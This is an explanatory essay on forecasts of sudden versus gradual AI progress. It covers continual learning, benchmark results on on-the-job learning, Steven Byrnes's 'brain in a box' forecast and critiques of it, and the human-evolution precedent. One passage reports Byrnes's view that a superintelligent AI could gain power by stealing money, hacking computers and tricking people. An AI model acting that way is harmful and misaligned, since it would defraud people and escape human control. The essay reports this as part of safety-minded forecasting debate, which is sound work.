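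Playing the saxophone is a physical skill, so the comparison is weaker for office work, much of which people teach in writing. Patel's later essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, has a better example. A biologist told him that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that developers could easily train a model to do that. Patel answers that they would have to repeat the training for each laboratory's way of preparing slides, and then for the next small task. Most jobs contain many such tasks, which change from day to day, so an employee who needed a separate training project for each one would not be worth hiring.

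So in June 2025 Patel thought that if AI progress stopped, models would replace less than a quarter of white-collar employment. He expected solving continual learning to bring "a huge discontinuity in the value of the models". He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

Part of his reason was that copies of a model could combine what they learned. Ten thousand copies working eight hours a day would accumulate about 40 working years of experience every day. Much of it would be repetitive, but no human employee can learn from so many colleagues at once.

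Ryan Greenblatt replied that the gap was a matter of degree. He thought people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning. He thought models were worse than people at judging their own work and learned less from each experience, but were improving at both. He also thought software agents had more pressing weaknesses at the time. METR's time horizon has since risen from about two hours to a work week, so programming agents have become much better without human-like learning on the job.

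Greenblatt's reply also contains one of the best arguments for a jump. He estimated that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and expected training runs to soon reach 10²⁷, enough for about 3,300 lifetimes. If an algorithm learned as well as the best human learners and used no more computation than a brain, existing computers could make it vastly superhuman almost immediately. But the first version might need much more computation for each experience, and estimates of the brain's computation are very uncertain.

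### Sutskever's learner

Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that the emphasis on continual learning was correct, but he started from the claim that models generalize much worse than people. He described asking a model to fix a bug. The model introduced a second bug, and when he pointed that out, it brought back the first. Models that did this also scored well on hard tests.

Sutskever suspected that developers were designing reinforcement learning tasks to resemble the tests used to evaluate models. That would raise scores without improving other work if models generalize poorly. He compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and learns every technique. A second student practises for 100 hours and also does well. Sutskever and Patel both expected the second student to have the better career, because she needed so little practice.

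People's advantage may come from a head start that evolution gave them. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement, and it may be part of why a teenager can learn to drive in ten hours. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and both are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. He concludes that people may have a better way of learning. His argument is suggestive but not conclusive, because people may do mathematics with abilities that evolved for language or navigation.

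Sutskever thinks part of the answer is a value function, a running estimate of how well things are going. A teenage driver can tell at once that a turn went badly, while a model in the simplest kind of reinforcement learning might take thousands of steps before receiving a score. He added that anything a value function can do is also possible without one, only more slowly, so this part of the gap is again a matter of degree. He would not discuss the deeper principle he thinks is missing, which makes that part of his case hard to assess.

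Sutskever also objects to picturing general AI as a system that can already do every job. By that standard, "a human being is not an AGI", because people rely on learning as they go. The system he imagines, which he compares to a brilliant 15-year-old, would still have to learn a job after release. He expected a system that learns as well as a person to arrive in 5 to 20 years.

Patel argued that if copies of a model pooled what they learned, the model would become superintelligent in practice without any better algorithm. Sutskever answered that very rapid economic growth was possible but its speed was hard to predict, because different parts of the world move at different speeds. He expected competing companies to specialize, since becoming excellent at a field such as litigation would take a large investment that others would not want to repeat. Patel objected that the first company with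 such a model could put a copy in every job, which Sutskever called a valid argument.

How well pooling works depends on where the copies store what they learn. If they store it in notes, the files are easy to copy, but the lessons of a million workers won't fit in one context. If they store it in their weights, Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra suggested to Patel that agents could bring their experience back to a central model, which would train on it in batches. The central model would then improve in steps, perhaps weekly. Customers might also refuse to share what an agent had learned while working for them.

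### Nine strong steps and one weak one

Patel's first essay predicted a jump in value, which doesn't require an equally large jump in ability. Suppose a job has ten steps, and a mistake in any of them ruins it. A system does nine steps with 99% reliability and the tenth with reliability p. If the steps are independent, it completes the job with probability

0.99⁹ × p ≈ 0.914 × p

| Reliability of the weak step | Average over all ten steps | Whole job succeeds |
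|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.1% | 9% |
| 30% | 92.1% | 27% |
| 50% | 94.1% | 46% |
| 70% | 96.1% | 64% |
| 90% | 98.1% | 82% |
| 99% | 99.0% | 90% |

From the first row to the last, average reliability rises by 9 points, and the job goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding. An index that averages many skills would show only modest progress while the system became ten times as useful.

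In the middle rows, the job's success rate rises in proportion to the reliability of the weak step, so the bottleneck makes an improvement in that step matter more but doesn't make it sudden. If developers need five versions to raise the step's reliability from 10% to 99%, customers see five improvements. Usefulness jumps only if the weak step itself improves all at once.

Even then, the effect on the whole economy is smaller when jobs have different bottlenecks. Suppose that among 100 such jobs, 20 have learning on the job as their only weak step, 30 have learning and one other weak step, and 50 have one weak step unrelated to learning. If the success rate on learning rises from 10% to 99% overnight, the first 20 jobs reach a 90% success rate, the next 30 reach only 9%, and the other 50 don't change. The average rises from about 7% to 25%. That is a big change for one idea, but the 30 jobs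 with two weak steps still need another advance.

People can also do the weak step themselves. The job then succeeds 90% of the time, and if all steps take equally long, the person spends a tenth of the time the whole job used to take. Automating the last step saves only that tenth, but it also removes the limit that human time puts on the number of jobs, so output could still jump where demand is large.

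John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, described the same effect in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), a discussion on Patel's podcast. A model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make its user a hundred times more productive, because the areas where its judgement is worse limit the work. Each new model catches up in some of those areas. People are amazed and call the new model general AI, but after about a month it starts to feel dumb.

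Continual learning could be a more important bottleneck than any single step, since a system that learned on the job might improve at all ten steps. That would support Patel's first argument. But the field's history suggests that solving one bottleneck tends to expose others. Patel lists general understanding, learning from a few examples, and reasoning as abilities that people once thought would be sufficient for general AI.

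### Patel's second essay

In December 2025 Patel wrote that solving continual learning "won't be a singular one-and-done achievement". He compared it to in-context learning, which GPT-3 showed could be powerful in 2020. Models can now use much longer contexts and understand them better, but they could still improve. He thought companies would probably release something called continual learning in 2026, and that reaching human level might take another 5 to 10 years.

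He also no longer expected the first company to pull far ahead of its competitors, because using the new feature would reveal how it worked, and they would copy and improve it. Sutskever was less sure that they could copy it. He thought a successful product would show others that something different was possible, but not how to do it. Reasoning models are the best recent precedent. OpenAI released the first in September 2024, and Google and DeepSeek had their own within about four months.

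In June, Patel already expected "a broken early version" to appear first and give plenty of warning, so the second essay is less of a reversal than it seems. His main change was to expect the intermediate versions to spread the gains over time and between companies. He also predicted that by 2030 models would have made significant progress on continual learning without automating all knowledge work, and that by then he would be pointing to other missing abilities.

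Gradual progress of this kind could still be very fast. In a comment on the June essay, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast of rapid AI progress, described a faster version in which developers would retrain a model every week, and later every day, on experience from its work. The first method would be inelegant, but better ones would follow within months because AI systems would by then be speeding up research. He gave even odds of flexible learning on the job by the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel's estimate.

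### Tests and products in 2026

A test of continual learning has to separate what a system learned on the job from what it could already do. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, ran each system twice, once with access to its past experience and once without. They measured

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If a system scores 40 without experience and 55 with it, and the maximum is 100, its gain is 15/60, or 25%.

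In one task, the system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing labels. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for some other products. The system can make up to 15 queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer, so it should benefit from remembering how the database works. Halfway through, the tables change, and some of what it has learned is no longer true.

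The best gain across six such tasks was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with no special memory system, just the full record of earlier work in its context. With GPT-5.4, keeping the full record produced a 20.1% gain, while ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons, produced an 8.6% gain and cost over three times as much. Another memory system, Mem0, tied with the full record. Systems often failed to correct early mistakes or drew false general lessons, so their notes could make them perform worse.

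Progress was also uneven. The best system clearly learned in sales forecasting and in monitoring radio signals, but it barely learned in poker, in programming within one codebase, or in comparing medical studies. We would expect this pattern if continual learning consisted of several skills that improve separately. But a single missing mechanism could also produce it if some of the tasks were harder to learn than others.

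*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, is closer to ordinary work. Each of its 120 tasks has five assignments for the same role, and later assignments draw on earlier ones. In one task, an engineer lists the bug fixes a chip design needs and must later use the list to test the design and warn customers. An agent must satisfy every item on a checklist, 27 items on average, before it can move on. Claude Opus 5 passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished 23.3% of the tasks, the best result among 17 combinations of model and software. GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable models were not tested.

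These low figures don't necessarily mean that the agent failed to learn. A system with a constant 75% chance of passing each assignment it reaches would pass 46% of all assignments and finish 24% of the tasks, which nearly matches Opus 5's results. The later assignments are also harder, so an agent could learn something and still have a constant pass rate. To find out whether the agent learned, researchers would have to repeat the exam with its memory erased before each task, which the exam's developers recommend but have not reported doing.

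The exam does show how much the software around a model matters. The same six models passed 28% of assignments on average with an agent program called Hermes-Agent and 17% with another called OpenClaw. The programs differ in more than memory, but the gap suggests that developers can make agents better at connected work without changing the models' weights.

*ContinualSkillBench* (2026), another test of continual learning, gives agents sequences of 100 tasks and lets them write reusable skills as they go. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) applies the idea to machine-learning research. Neither Asawa and colleagues nor *Continual Learning Exam* tested methods that update a model's weights, so their results don't show how much progress those methods have made.

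Updating a model while limiting forgetting already helps in narrow uses. In *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, Feuerriegel (2026) studied five years of Bosch data covering 25 product configurations. The model had to learn each new configuration without getting worse at the old ones, and storing all the old data was impractical. Continual-learning methods cut cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives. Predicting maintenance is far from learning a profession, but even a partial solution to continual learning was useful here.

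Products have partial solutions too. Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex can save memories and skills for later work, and can choose some of what to keep. In September 2026 a paid advertisement on Patel's podcast described his team using an agent called Grok Bot to suggest edits and choose clips, one of the tasks he had complained about in 2025. The agent works from a file of Patel's preferences, and he reviews its choices. An advertisement is weak evidence of quality, but the arrangement fits the gradual view well, because written notes replace some of the learning and a person checks the step where the agent is weak.

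So far, the record fits Patel's December expectation better than it fits a single breakthrough. Several companies have useful but limited forms of continual learning, and the best system tested captured about a quarter of the possible gain. These results don't refute the prediction of a jump in value, which was about systems that learn as well as people do, because none of the tested systems comes close to that. The strongest evidence for the prediction would be a new method whose first version captured most of the gain on Asawa and colleagues' test and then did as well in ordinary jobs.

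## Steven Byrnes's forecast of a sudden brain-like AI

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's algorithms, expects a system that learns as people do to appear almost fully formed. He thinks a small group will build it on ordinary chips, and that it will go from obscurity to superintelligence within two years. By superintelligence, he means an AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He published the forecast in June 2025 as *Foom & Doom 1: "Brain in a box in a basement"* ("foom" is slang for an AI's sudden rise in ability). His is the fullest case for a jump, because he accepts all five steps of the argument and gives numerical estimates for the last two.

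### The premises

Byrnes starts from the premise that language models owe most of their ability to imitation. A model that sees people write something in a certain context becomes more likely to write it in similar contexts. This produces impressive abilities quickly, because people have already done the thinking, but Byrnes expects them to level off near existing human knowledge. He doesn't think reinforcement learning or better software can change that, so he expects that language models will never reach superintelligence. *Foom & Doom 1* states this premise without defending it. As an illustration, Byrnes notes that no AI could found a company and bring it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. A commenter objected that hardly any person could either. Byrnes replied that he meant it as an example of what exams fail to measure, not as a definition of general AI.

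Byrnes argues that people learn differently from language models. Someone who hears a remark she doesn't understand says "huh?" instead of repeating it. Deaf children in Nicaragua who grew up without a grammatical language created one of their own, but a language model trained on text without grammar would not start producing grammatical sentences.

Byrnes takes the brain as evidence that a better algorithm exists and is fairly simple. He thinks human intelligence comes mainly from the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which he sees as a single learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units. The need to fit the whole brain's design in the genome also limits how complicated it can be. People with that same design developed farming, science and computers, although they didn't evolve for any of them. Nobody knows how the cortex works, so Byrnes concludes that researchers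 have yet to discover an important learning algorithm.

He expects that algorithm to need very little computation. He guesses that training a human-level system from scratch would take about 2 × 10²² operations, a thousandth of what GPT-4 took. A single gaming graphics card could do it, though perhaps only over many months. With ten H100s, a type of chip common in data centers, he expects training to take a couple of weeks. These estimates roughly agree, since ten H100s at full speed perform about 10²² operations in two weeks. But his figure is a fifteenth of Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of the computation a brain does in a lifetime. If neurons do more computation than people think, as Sutskever suspects, Byrnes's estimate could be far too low.

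Byrnes's most unusual premise is that little research separates an apparently irrelevant system from a superhuman one. A learner that doesn't imitate people produces no impressive results until it understands a good deal. He compares this to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Getting it to the level of a skilled player took a lot of work, he says, but it needed very little more to go far beyond the best players. He thinks anything that could keep a brain-like learner from becoming superintelligent would also keep it from doing useful intellectual work. Once it could do such work, developers could add simulated neurons, speed it up, make it more curious, or let copies pool what they learn. If they got stuck, some 100,000 papers on the details of the brain would help.

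| Quantity | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|
| Time until the new kind of AI arrives | probably 5 to 25 years from 2025 |
| Hardware for training and use | about one gaming graphics card |
| Research between the first impressive result and superintelligence | 0 to 30 person-years |
| Calendar time for the same stretch | 0 to 2 years |

*AI 2027* expects that stretch to take millions of person-years of research.

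The new system would not know everything at first. If asked about cryptocurrency, it might have to spend a day reading and experimenting, but it would learn as much in that day as a human would in months or years of study. Byrnes gives this answer to Sutskever's point that a better learner still has to learn each job.

### Why a gradual approach could end sharply

Byrnes expects gradual research to bring a sudden change in AI's abilities, with the resulting systems able to do things that language models can't. People have worked on theories of the cortex for decades and will probably continue to make slow progress.

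Suppose one scale measured all ability, with the best human experts at 100. Language models stay at 80, while an obscure new method starts at zero and gains 10 points a year. For eight years, people outside its small field have little reason to care about it. Then it overtakes language models, and two years later it matches the best experts. If language models had stayed at 95 instead, the new method would have gone from overtaking them to matching the experts in only six months. Better language models therefore make the new method's rise look more sudden.

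But the best available AI never jumps in this example. It stays at 80 for eight years and then gains 10 points a year. People who ignored the new method are surprised, but by AI Impacts' measure there is no discontinuity. Ability itself would jump only if the new method covered the last stretch much faster than the earlier ones, so the forecast depends on the estimate of 0 to 30 person-years. Byrnes thinks that at the low end, a single training run might pass both thresholds, perhaps within the same week.

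He explains the difference from other forecasts of rapid change with a rough formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving AI, and recalcitrance is how hard AI is to improve. *AI 2027* predicts rapid change because AI systems will do more and more of the research, which raises optimization power. Byrnes expects recalcitrance to be low once somebody has the right algorithm. Self-improvement could shorten the transition further, but his forecast doesn't depend on it.

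### Chips that already exist

Nobody had the hardware to exploit the transformer fully in 2017, but Byrnes expects that when a brain-like algorithm arrives, there will already be enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs at human speed. One working program could therefore become an enormous workforce as fast as its owner could rent chips or the program could hack into them.

Cheap training would also let tens of thousands of groups develop the technology, so rules aimed at a few giant data centers would help only a little. A developer with a long lead could choose to go slowly, but Byrnes thinks that would lengthen the transition by months at best.

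Greenblatt, Byrnes's most detailed critic, points out in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1* that plentiful hardware can also make the transition more gradual. An algorithm a thousand times less efficient than the brain would still work on a large enough cluster, so somebody would probably train an inefficient version first. He expects a system trained on a big cluster to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

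His earlier estimates suggest how long the gap between those two points might last. A training run of 10²⁷ operations could succeed with an algorithm about 3,300 times less efficient than a brain. Matching the brain would then take about eight years if efficiency doubled every 8.4 months, as Ho and colleagues estimated for language models, or about three years if it doubled every three months.

Byrnes told another commenter who raised a similar point that researchers will make the algorithm efficient while it is still obscure. They already try to make their small models run well on existing chips, so much of that work will be done by the time the method does anything impressive. This is plausible for academics with a few graphics cards. But investors have already backed LeCun's unproven alternative to language models on a large scale, so a promising new method might get a large cluster long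 before it is efficient.

### General intelligence as an all-or-nothing property

The alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis has a different argument for a jump, which doesn't depend on the cortex or on cheap training. He thinks a mind either has general intelligence or lacks it. He compares it to Turing completeness, the ability to run any program given enough time and memory, which a computer also either has or lacks. He thinks a general intelligence can similarly form a concept of anything it encounters, up to the limits of its working memory, and then build further concepts on that one, while other systems rely on rules of thumb that trial and error must correct in every new environment.

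Byrnes's evidence is that people seem able to understand whatever they study, including the behaviour of every animal. If generality came in degrees, he would expect octopuses to carry out successful plans that no person could understand. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because people might mistake a pattern they can't understand for noise.

Ruthenis also expects little warning. From the outside, a weak general AI looks much like a very capable system that isn't general, so developers might keep training it until it was far beyond human level. Because it could learn from everything people have written, it would skip the centuries people needed to build up their culture.

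Critics have objected to the comparison with computers. Even a simple rule for updating a row of black and white cells can be Turing complete. If generality works the same way, AI systems may have had it since the 1990s. Turing completeness also doesn't measure usefulness. A home computer from 1980 and a modern data center can run the same programs in principle, but the data center is trillions of times faster.

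Another critic accepts that universality is all-or-nothing but thinks the abilities behind it grow continuously, so a system that has just become universal would be hardly more capable than one that almost is. Ruthenis replies that universality lets a system build on its own ideas without waiting for experiments. The critic answers that AI research already has many feedback loops and asks why this one would be much stronger.

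The critic's position seems better supported. Even if the property is binary, its first appearance wouldn't by itself be a discontinuity. The claim is also hard to test, as Ruthenis recognizes. A small discovery might only combine known ideas, and a very large one would require genius that most people also lack, even though he counts nearly all people as generally intelligent.

### Weaker versions and mixtures

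Greenblatt thinks partial versions of a brain-like algorithm would be useful, especially in combination with language models. Developers would notice them and build them into existing products, so the new method would change the pace of existing progress rather than cause a sudden jump.

Byrnes doubts that the parts would mix well. He thinks developers already know the brain's other useful tricks, such as learning from errors in predicted reward, and that the missing part is the cortex's algorithm. He also thinks imitation would get in the way, just as a student who automatically repeated whatever her teacher wrote would probably understand less. Greenblatt answers that the brain's algorithm doesn't have to use imitation, as long as developers can find some way to combine the two.

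Recent history supports Greenblatt's view. AlphaZero showed in 2017 what reinforcement learning can do without human examples, but reinforcement learning became useful for general reasoning when developers applied it to models that had already learned from human text. A brain-like algorithm might be an exception, but developers would have strong reasons to try combining it with such models.

The two also draw different lessons from Go. Greenblatt measures skill in standard deviations above the median human player, putting a skilled player at 2 and a strongly superhuman program at about 7.5. He estimates that in Go, each tenfold increase in computation added 2 to 4 standard deviations, and that going from the skilled player's level to the program's took 30 to 300 times more computation. For AI systems that match top human experts, he expects a tenfold increase to add only about 1.2 standard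 deviations. At that rate, the same gain of 5.5 standard deviations would take nearly 40,000 times more computation.

How serious an obstacle this is to a sharp rise depends on how much computation the first human-level system needs. Starting from Byrnes's figure of 2 × 10²² operations, a 40,000-fold increase gives 8 × 10²⁶, which is within the size of training run that Greenblatt expected developers to reach soon. If the first system already needed a cluster of that size, further improvement would have to wait for many more chips or better algorithms. Much of their disagreement about speed is therefore about how much computation the first version needs.

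Greenblatt adds that earlier programs took many years to pass through the human range in chess and Go. Byrnes compares those earlier Go programs to language models and AlphaGo to the new kind of AI. Greenblatt points out that, by this analogy, language models would first automate a large share of human work, and the new kind of AI would then overtake the best people over a year or two, using vast computing resources. That would still be fast, but it doesn't match the forecast of a "brain in a box in a basement".

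Greenblatt gives about a 3% chance that, before a larger group builds powerful AI, a small team with fewer than 32 H100s, or the equivalent, will take a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks. He gives about a 10% chance that, before AI fully automates AI research, there will be a smaller surprise, a sudden leap worth at least two years of AI progress. A two-year leap would matter a great deal to competitors, but it is well short of the ten years that AI Impacts calls substantial.

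### The simplicity of the brain's algorithm

One commenter argued that evolution works in small steps, each of which has to help, so the brain's algorithm probably consists of many innovations that are useful separately. If there were twenty, researchers might find a few, build something modest and then need years to find the rest. Byrnes replied that his claim concerns only what happens after the first impressive result, and that a system might need nearly all the innovations to produce that result.

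Another commenter supported him with a comparison to steam engines. Engineers developed the modern engine by improving cruder ones that worked, but someone who copies a finished engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. The comparison holds if researchers find the algorithm by copying the brain. If they invent it by trial and error, they will tend to keep changes that help, so weaker working versions will come first.

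Greenblatt also doubts that a simple core would mean quick development. He says a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, yet getting them to their present level took many years of research. He thinks the brain is far more complex than these models. Byrnes answers that much of the brain's complexity is irrelevant to intelligence. For example, developers wouldn't need to copy the circuits that specify which muscles to contract during vomiting.

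A more basic objection is that AI researchers may already have the algorithm. One commenter quoted Beren Millidge, who has a background in neuroscience, as writing that machine-learning models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". Another commenter, who had modelled deeper parts of the brain, thought the cortex and transformers do roughly the same kind of thing, and expected general AI to be a language model with some extra parts.

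Byrnes's evidence against Millidge's view is that theories of the cortex disagree, and that simulations based on them have no modern practical use. This shows that neuroscientists lack a working theory, but AI engineers could still have found an equivalent algorithm without recognizing it in the brain. Millidge's view isn't proved either, but if it is right, the main discovery in Byrnes's forecast has already happened, and progress since then has been mostly gradual.

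### Time for training and experiments

A human brain needs many years of upbringing before it can do science. One commenter concluded that even a perfect copy of the brain's algorithm would look useless without a similar education, so the failure of today's simulations proves little. Byrnes partly agreed and reworded a sentence in his post, but he doesn't think the education would be hard to provide. Bright, curious people teach themselves from libraries and the internet, and he suggests that existing simulated environments and internet access would probably be enough. He expects training to run more than a hundred times faster than a human childhood, partly because many copies can gather experience at once.

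The objection may even support Byrnes's forecast. If a correct algorithm looks useless until it has had the right training, it could remain obscure until shortly before it becomes important.

The need for experiments is a more lasting limit. As another commenter noted, a Go program gets unlimited practice and an accurate score for free, while a failed experiment in most fields takes time and money. A superhuman chemist would still have to wait for a reaction to finish. Byrnes doesn't claim that the system could know things it had no way to work out. He thinks it could gain a great deal of power without new technology, by earning or stealing money, breaking into computers, and hiring or tricking people. So slow experiments would delay scientific advances more than they would delay the system's other effects on the world.

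### Language models as competitors and researchers

Byrnes says language models will not become superintelligent first. If they did, brain-like AI would arrive too late to cause the jump he describes.

Language models might also discover the new algorithm themselves, in which case AI would already be doing AI research when the jump came. In 2025 Byrnes expected them to help researchers only in the way that search engines and programming libraries do. He added that he wouldn't much care if he was wrong, because the dangerous period begins after the discovery. That is reasonable as a view about danger, but it would matter for discontinuity if he was wrong, because the same discovery would stand out less if AI had already sped up progress.

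Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, to answer the objection that somebody would already have found a much better kind of AI if one existed. A proof would have brought a million dollars and lasting fame, yet nobody had found one. In 2026 Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis with Claude. The example still shows that a valuable idea can stay hidden for more than 160 years, but it is now awkward for Byrnes because it also shows that a language model can help find such an idea in ways no search engine could.

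### Byrnes's view in 2026

Byrnes argued in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026) that the history of language models supports a sudden transition. Drawing on Gundlach and colleagues, he estimated that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer and a good choice of settings, had improved efficiency less than tenfold. He concluded that developers quickly get close to the best a given method can do, so a brain-like method would not need long refinement.

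As a check he looked at nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000, and training nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggested how the saving might divide:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithm) × 2.5 (engineering) × 8 (better data) = 600

Byrnes thinks two differences make the case for brain-like AI even stronger. It would not depend on human-made training data, so developers would not spend years improving the data. Its training runs would also be small, so developers could test changes quickly. He calls the comparison weak evidence and says he has never trained a language model.

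Slow improvement can mean that a method is near its limit or that improvements are hard to find. In Byrnes's breakdown, learning algorithms and engineering together improved efficiency by a factor of 12.5 in seven years. At that pace, an algorithm that started a thousand times less efficient than the brain would need about 19 years to catch up. His argument works only if the first impressive version is already close to its limit, which is the point in dispute.

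In mid-2026 he returned to his first premise. *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* argues that reinforcement learning has not made imitation less central. During imitation a model learns something from every token, while in reinforcement learning it may get one score for a very long answer. Even if half of the training computation went to reinforcement learning, he thinks it might supply only 0.01% of the information. He also illustrates the difference with the number of bits by which training narrows down a model's possible behaviour:

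bits = log₂(chance of success after training / chance before)

In his made-up example, imitation raises the chance of solving a task from almost nothing to 0.1%, which takes 322 bits. Reinforcement learning then raises it to 90%, which takes about 10 bits.

The calculation shows that most of what a model knows comes from people. But the last 10 bits turn a model that nearly always fails into one that usually succeeds, and Byrnes agrees that they make a large practical difference. The calculation therefore doesn't establish that there is a low limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve.

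Byrnes had seen some of the year's mathematical results by then, including the counterexample to the unit distance conjecture. They didn't change his mind, because mathematicians could understand the new work with concepts they already had. AlphaZero surpassed centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go in a few days, and he had seen no language model build a comparable body of new ideas. People took about 200 years to develop number theory to its present state. By that standard, almost no individual mathematician has shown the ability to build such a body of ideas either, though people as a group have.

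Byrnes still believed that people can figure things out over long periods in a way that language models can't, "not now and not ever". He admitted he found it tricky to predict from this limit what future models will be unable to do. He wrote this before GPT-6 Astra mastered ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games and the Riemann hypothesis was proved.

### Evidence that would settle it

Byrnes's premise about language models would be hard to defend if one of them founded and ran a large company without human help, or developed a new field of science whose concepts people had to study for years. More solved problems that specialists can quickly understand would be weaker evidence against it, because he already allows for them. The premise would gain support if models stopped improving on long, open-ended projects while developers kept adding computation and reinforcement learning.

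Byrnes's claim about the transition requires evidence from a brain-like system. The best evidence would be a program from a small group that learned language and other skills with little imitation, used only a few chips, and went from toy problems to work that no language model could do within months. If such systems instead sold well for years while performing like a mediocre employee, needed huge computing clusters, or first became useful as additions to language models, Greenblatt's account would be closer to the truth.

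Byrnes expects brain-like systems to look unimpressive until shortly before the end of their development. A method that will never work would look the same, so the lack of impressive brain-like systems today is not evidence for or against his forecast. His range of 5 to 25 years runs from 2030 to 2050, so a few more years without a breakthrough would be little evidence against it.

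## Precedents outside AI: human evolution and past technologies

Brain-like AI doesn't exist yet, so researchers use precedents to argue about how suddenly it would arrive. Those who expect a jump often cite human evolution, in which a few million years of small biological changes turned an ape into a species that builds nuclear reactors. Others argue for smooth progress from the history of technology, where large jumps are rare.

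### A small change to an ape

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued since the 2000s that AI will become powerful abruptly, and human evolution is one of his main examples. Our ancestors needed brains for chipping handaxes, carrying water and outwitting each other, but the same brains could also do nuclear physics. The human and chimpanzee lineages separated about seven million years ago, which left too little time for natural selection to add a separate ability for every modern subject. Yudkowsky infers that a small change improved many abilities at once, and that AI developers could find a similar change.

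*Missing gear for intelligence*, a wiki page on this argument, separates two versions of it. General intelligence might depend on a major conceptual breakthrough (a "secret sauce"), or only on a small last piece without which the rest works badly. Yudkowsky compares such a piece to a few simple gears that make up 2% of a machine's mass but contribute far more than 2% of its performance.

He also notes where the comparison fails. Evolution can't build a brain that is useless until the last part is added, because every ancestor had to survive with the brain it had. He suggests that the late change might have let the brain model or control itself, or perhaps only changed its motivation, such as by making it more curious. If the change was in motivation, he would not expect AI to jump at the same point.

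How sudden the change looks also depends on the period it is compared with. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander makes a deliberately crude conversion. Seven million years is 1.4% of the 500 million since complex animals became common, and 1.4% of AI's history since 1955 is about one year. But if the count starts with the first primates, perhaps 65 million years ago, seven million years correspond to seven or eight years of AI research.

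### Christiano's "Takeoff speeds"

In the best-known reply, the 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or passing on knowledge. Simple changes might have made them much better at all three, but selection for those changes was weak until such skills began to help individuals have more offspring. AI developers want useful systems from the start, so he expects them to make any simple improvement as soon as they can.

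Alexander compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products but forgets to set up a sales department. When it finally hires salespeople, sales suddenly jump from almost nothing to millions. The jump is possible only because the company spent years ignoring an obvious way to make money.

In his reply, Christiano explains how evolution could have missed something simple, but he also accepts that a simple change can have an enormous effect, which is much of what Yudkowsky claims. The question is then whether developers will miss such changes too. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo gives only about a 30% chance that people will keep pursuing every simple but powerful improvement. He points out that many AI researchers dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book about them in 1969.

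Ngo adds that developers can aim for usefulness but train for something else. They may reward whatever is easiest to measure and hope the resulting skills generalize, as Sutskever suspects companies already do. Developers could then repeat evolution's oversight, though competitors who noticed would have a strong reason to correct it.

Christiano's "slow" takeoff would still be very fast. He predicts that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, while doubling now takes roughly 25 years. AI Impacts checked whether past growth followed the same pattern, with each doubling preceded by one that took at most four times as long. It found exceptions only before about 3000 BC, a period for which output estimates are very rough.

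### A scaled-up primate brain

If the human brain is mostly a larger version of other primates' brains, human evolution looks more like scaling than like the discovery of a new algorithm. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel has produced the main evidence that the human brain fits this description. She estimates the number of cells in a brain by dissolving the tissue into a uniform liquid, staining the cell nuclei and counting those in a small sample.

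In rodents, neurons get larger as brains grow, so a rodent brain with as many neurons as a human one would weigh about 35 kilograms. In primates, the number of neurons grows roughly in proportion to brain size. A primate brain as heavy as ours should have about 93 billion neurons, and the human brain has about 86 billion.

| Species | Neurons in the brain | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Rhesus macaque | 6.4 billion | 1.7 billion |
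| Chimpanzee (estimate) | 28 billion | 6 billion |
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| African elephant | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |

An elephant has three times as many neurons as a person, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which helps control movement. People have far more neurons in the cortex than elephants do.

Neuron counts don't explain why the step from chimpanzee to human mattered so much. The number of neurons rises 4.4-fold from macaque to chimpanzee, with modest consequences, but only 3.1-fold from chimpanzee to human, a step that eventually led to spaceflight. Neuron counts also don't reveal whether the wiring changed in some important way.

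Yudkowsky and Christiano debated human evolution as a precedent in a long online exchange in September 2021. Yudkowsky asked why large animals had not become intelligent first if more neurons were enough, since extra neurons would have used a smaller share of an elephant's food. He concluded that our ancestors had better algorithms, which made extra neurons more worthwhile. Christiano replied that brains had been growing faster and faster in primates and birds long before humans appeared, so any point at which extra neurons became more worthwhile came much earlier than the split from chimpanzees.

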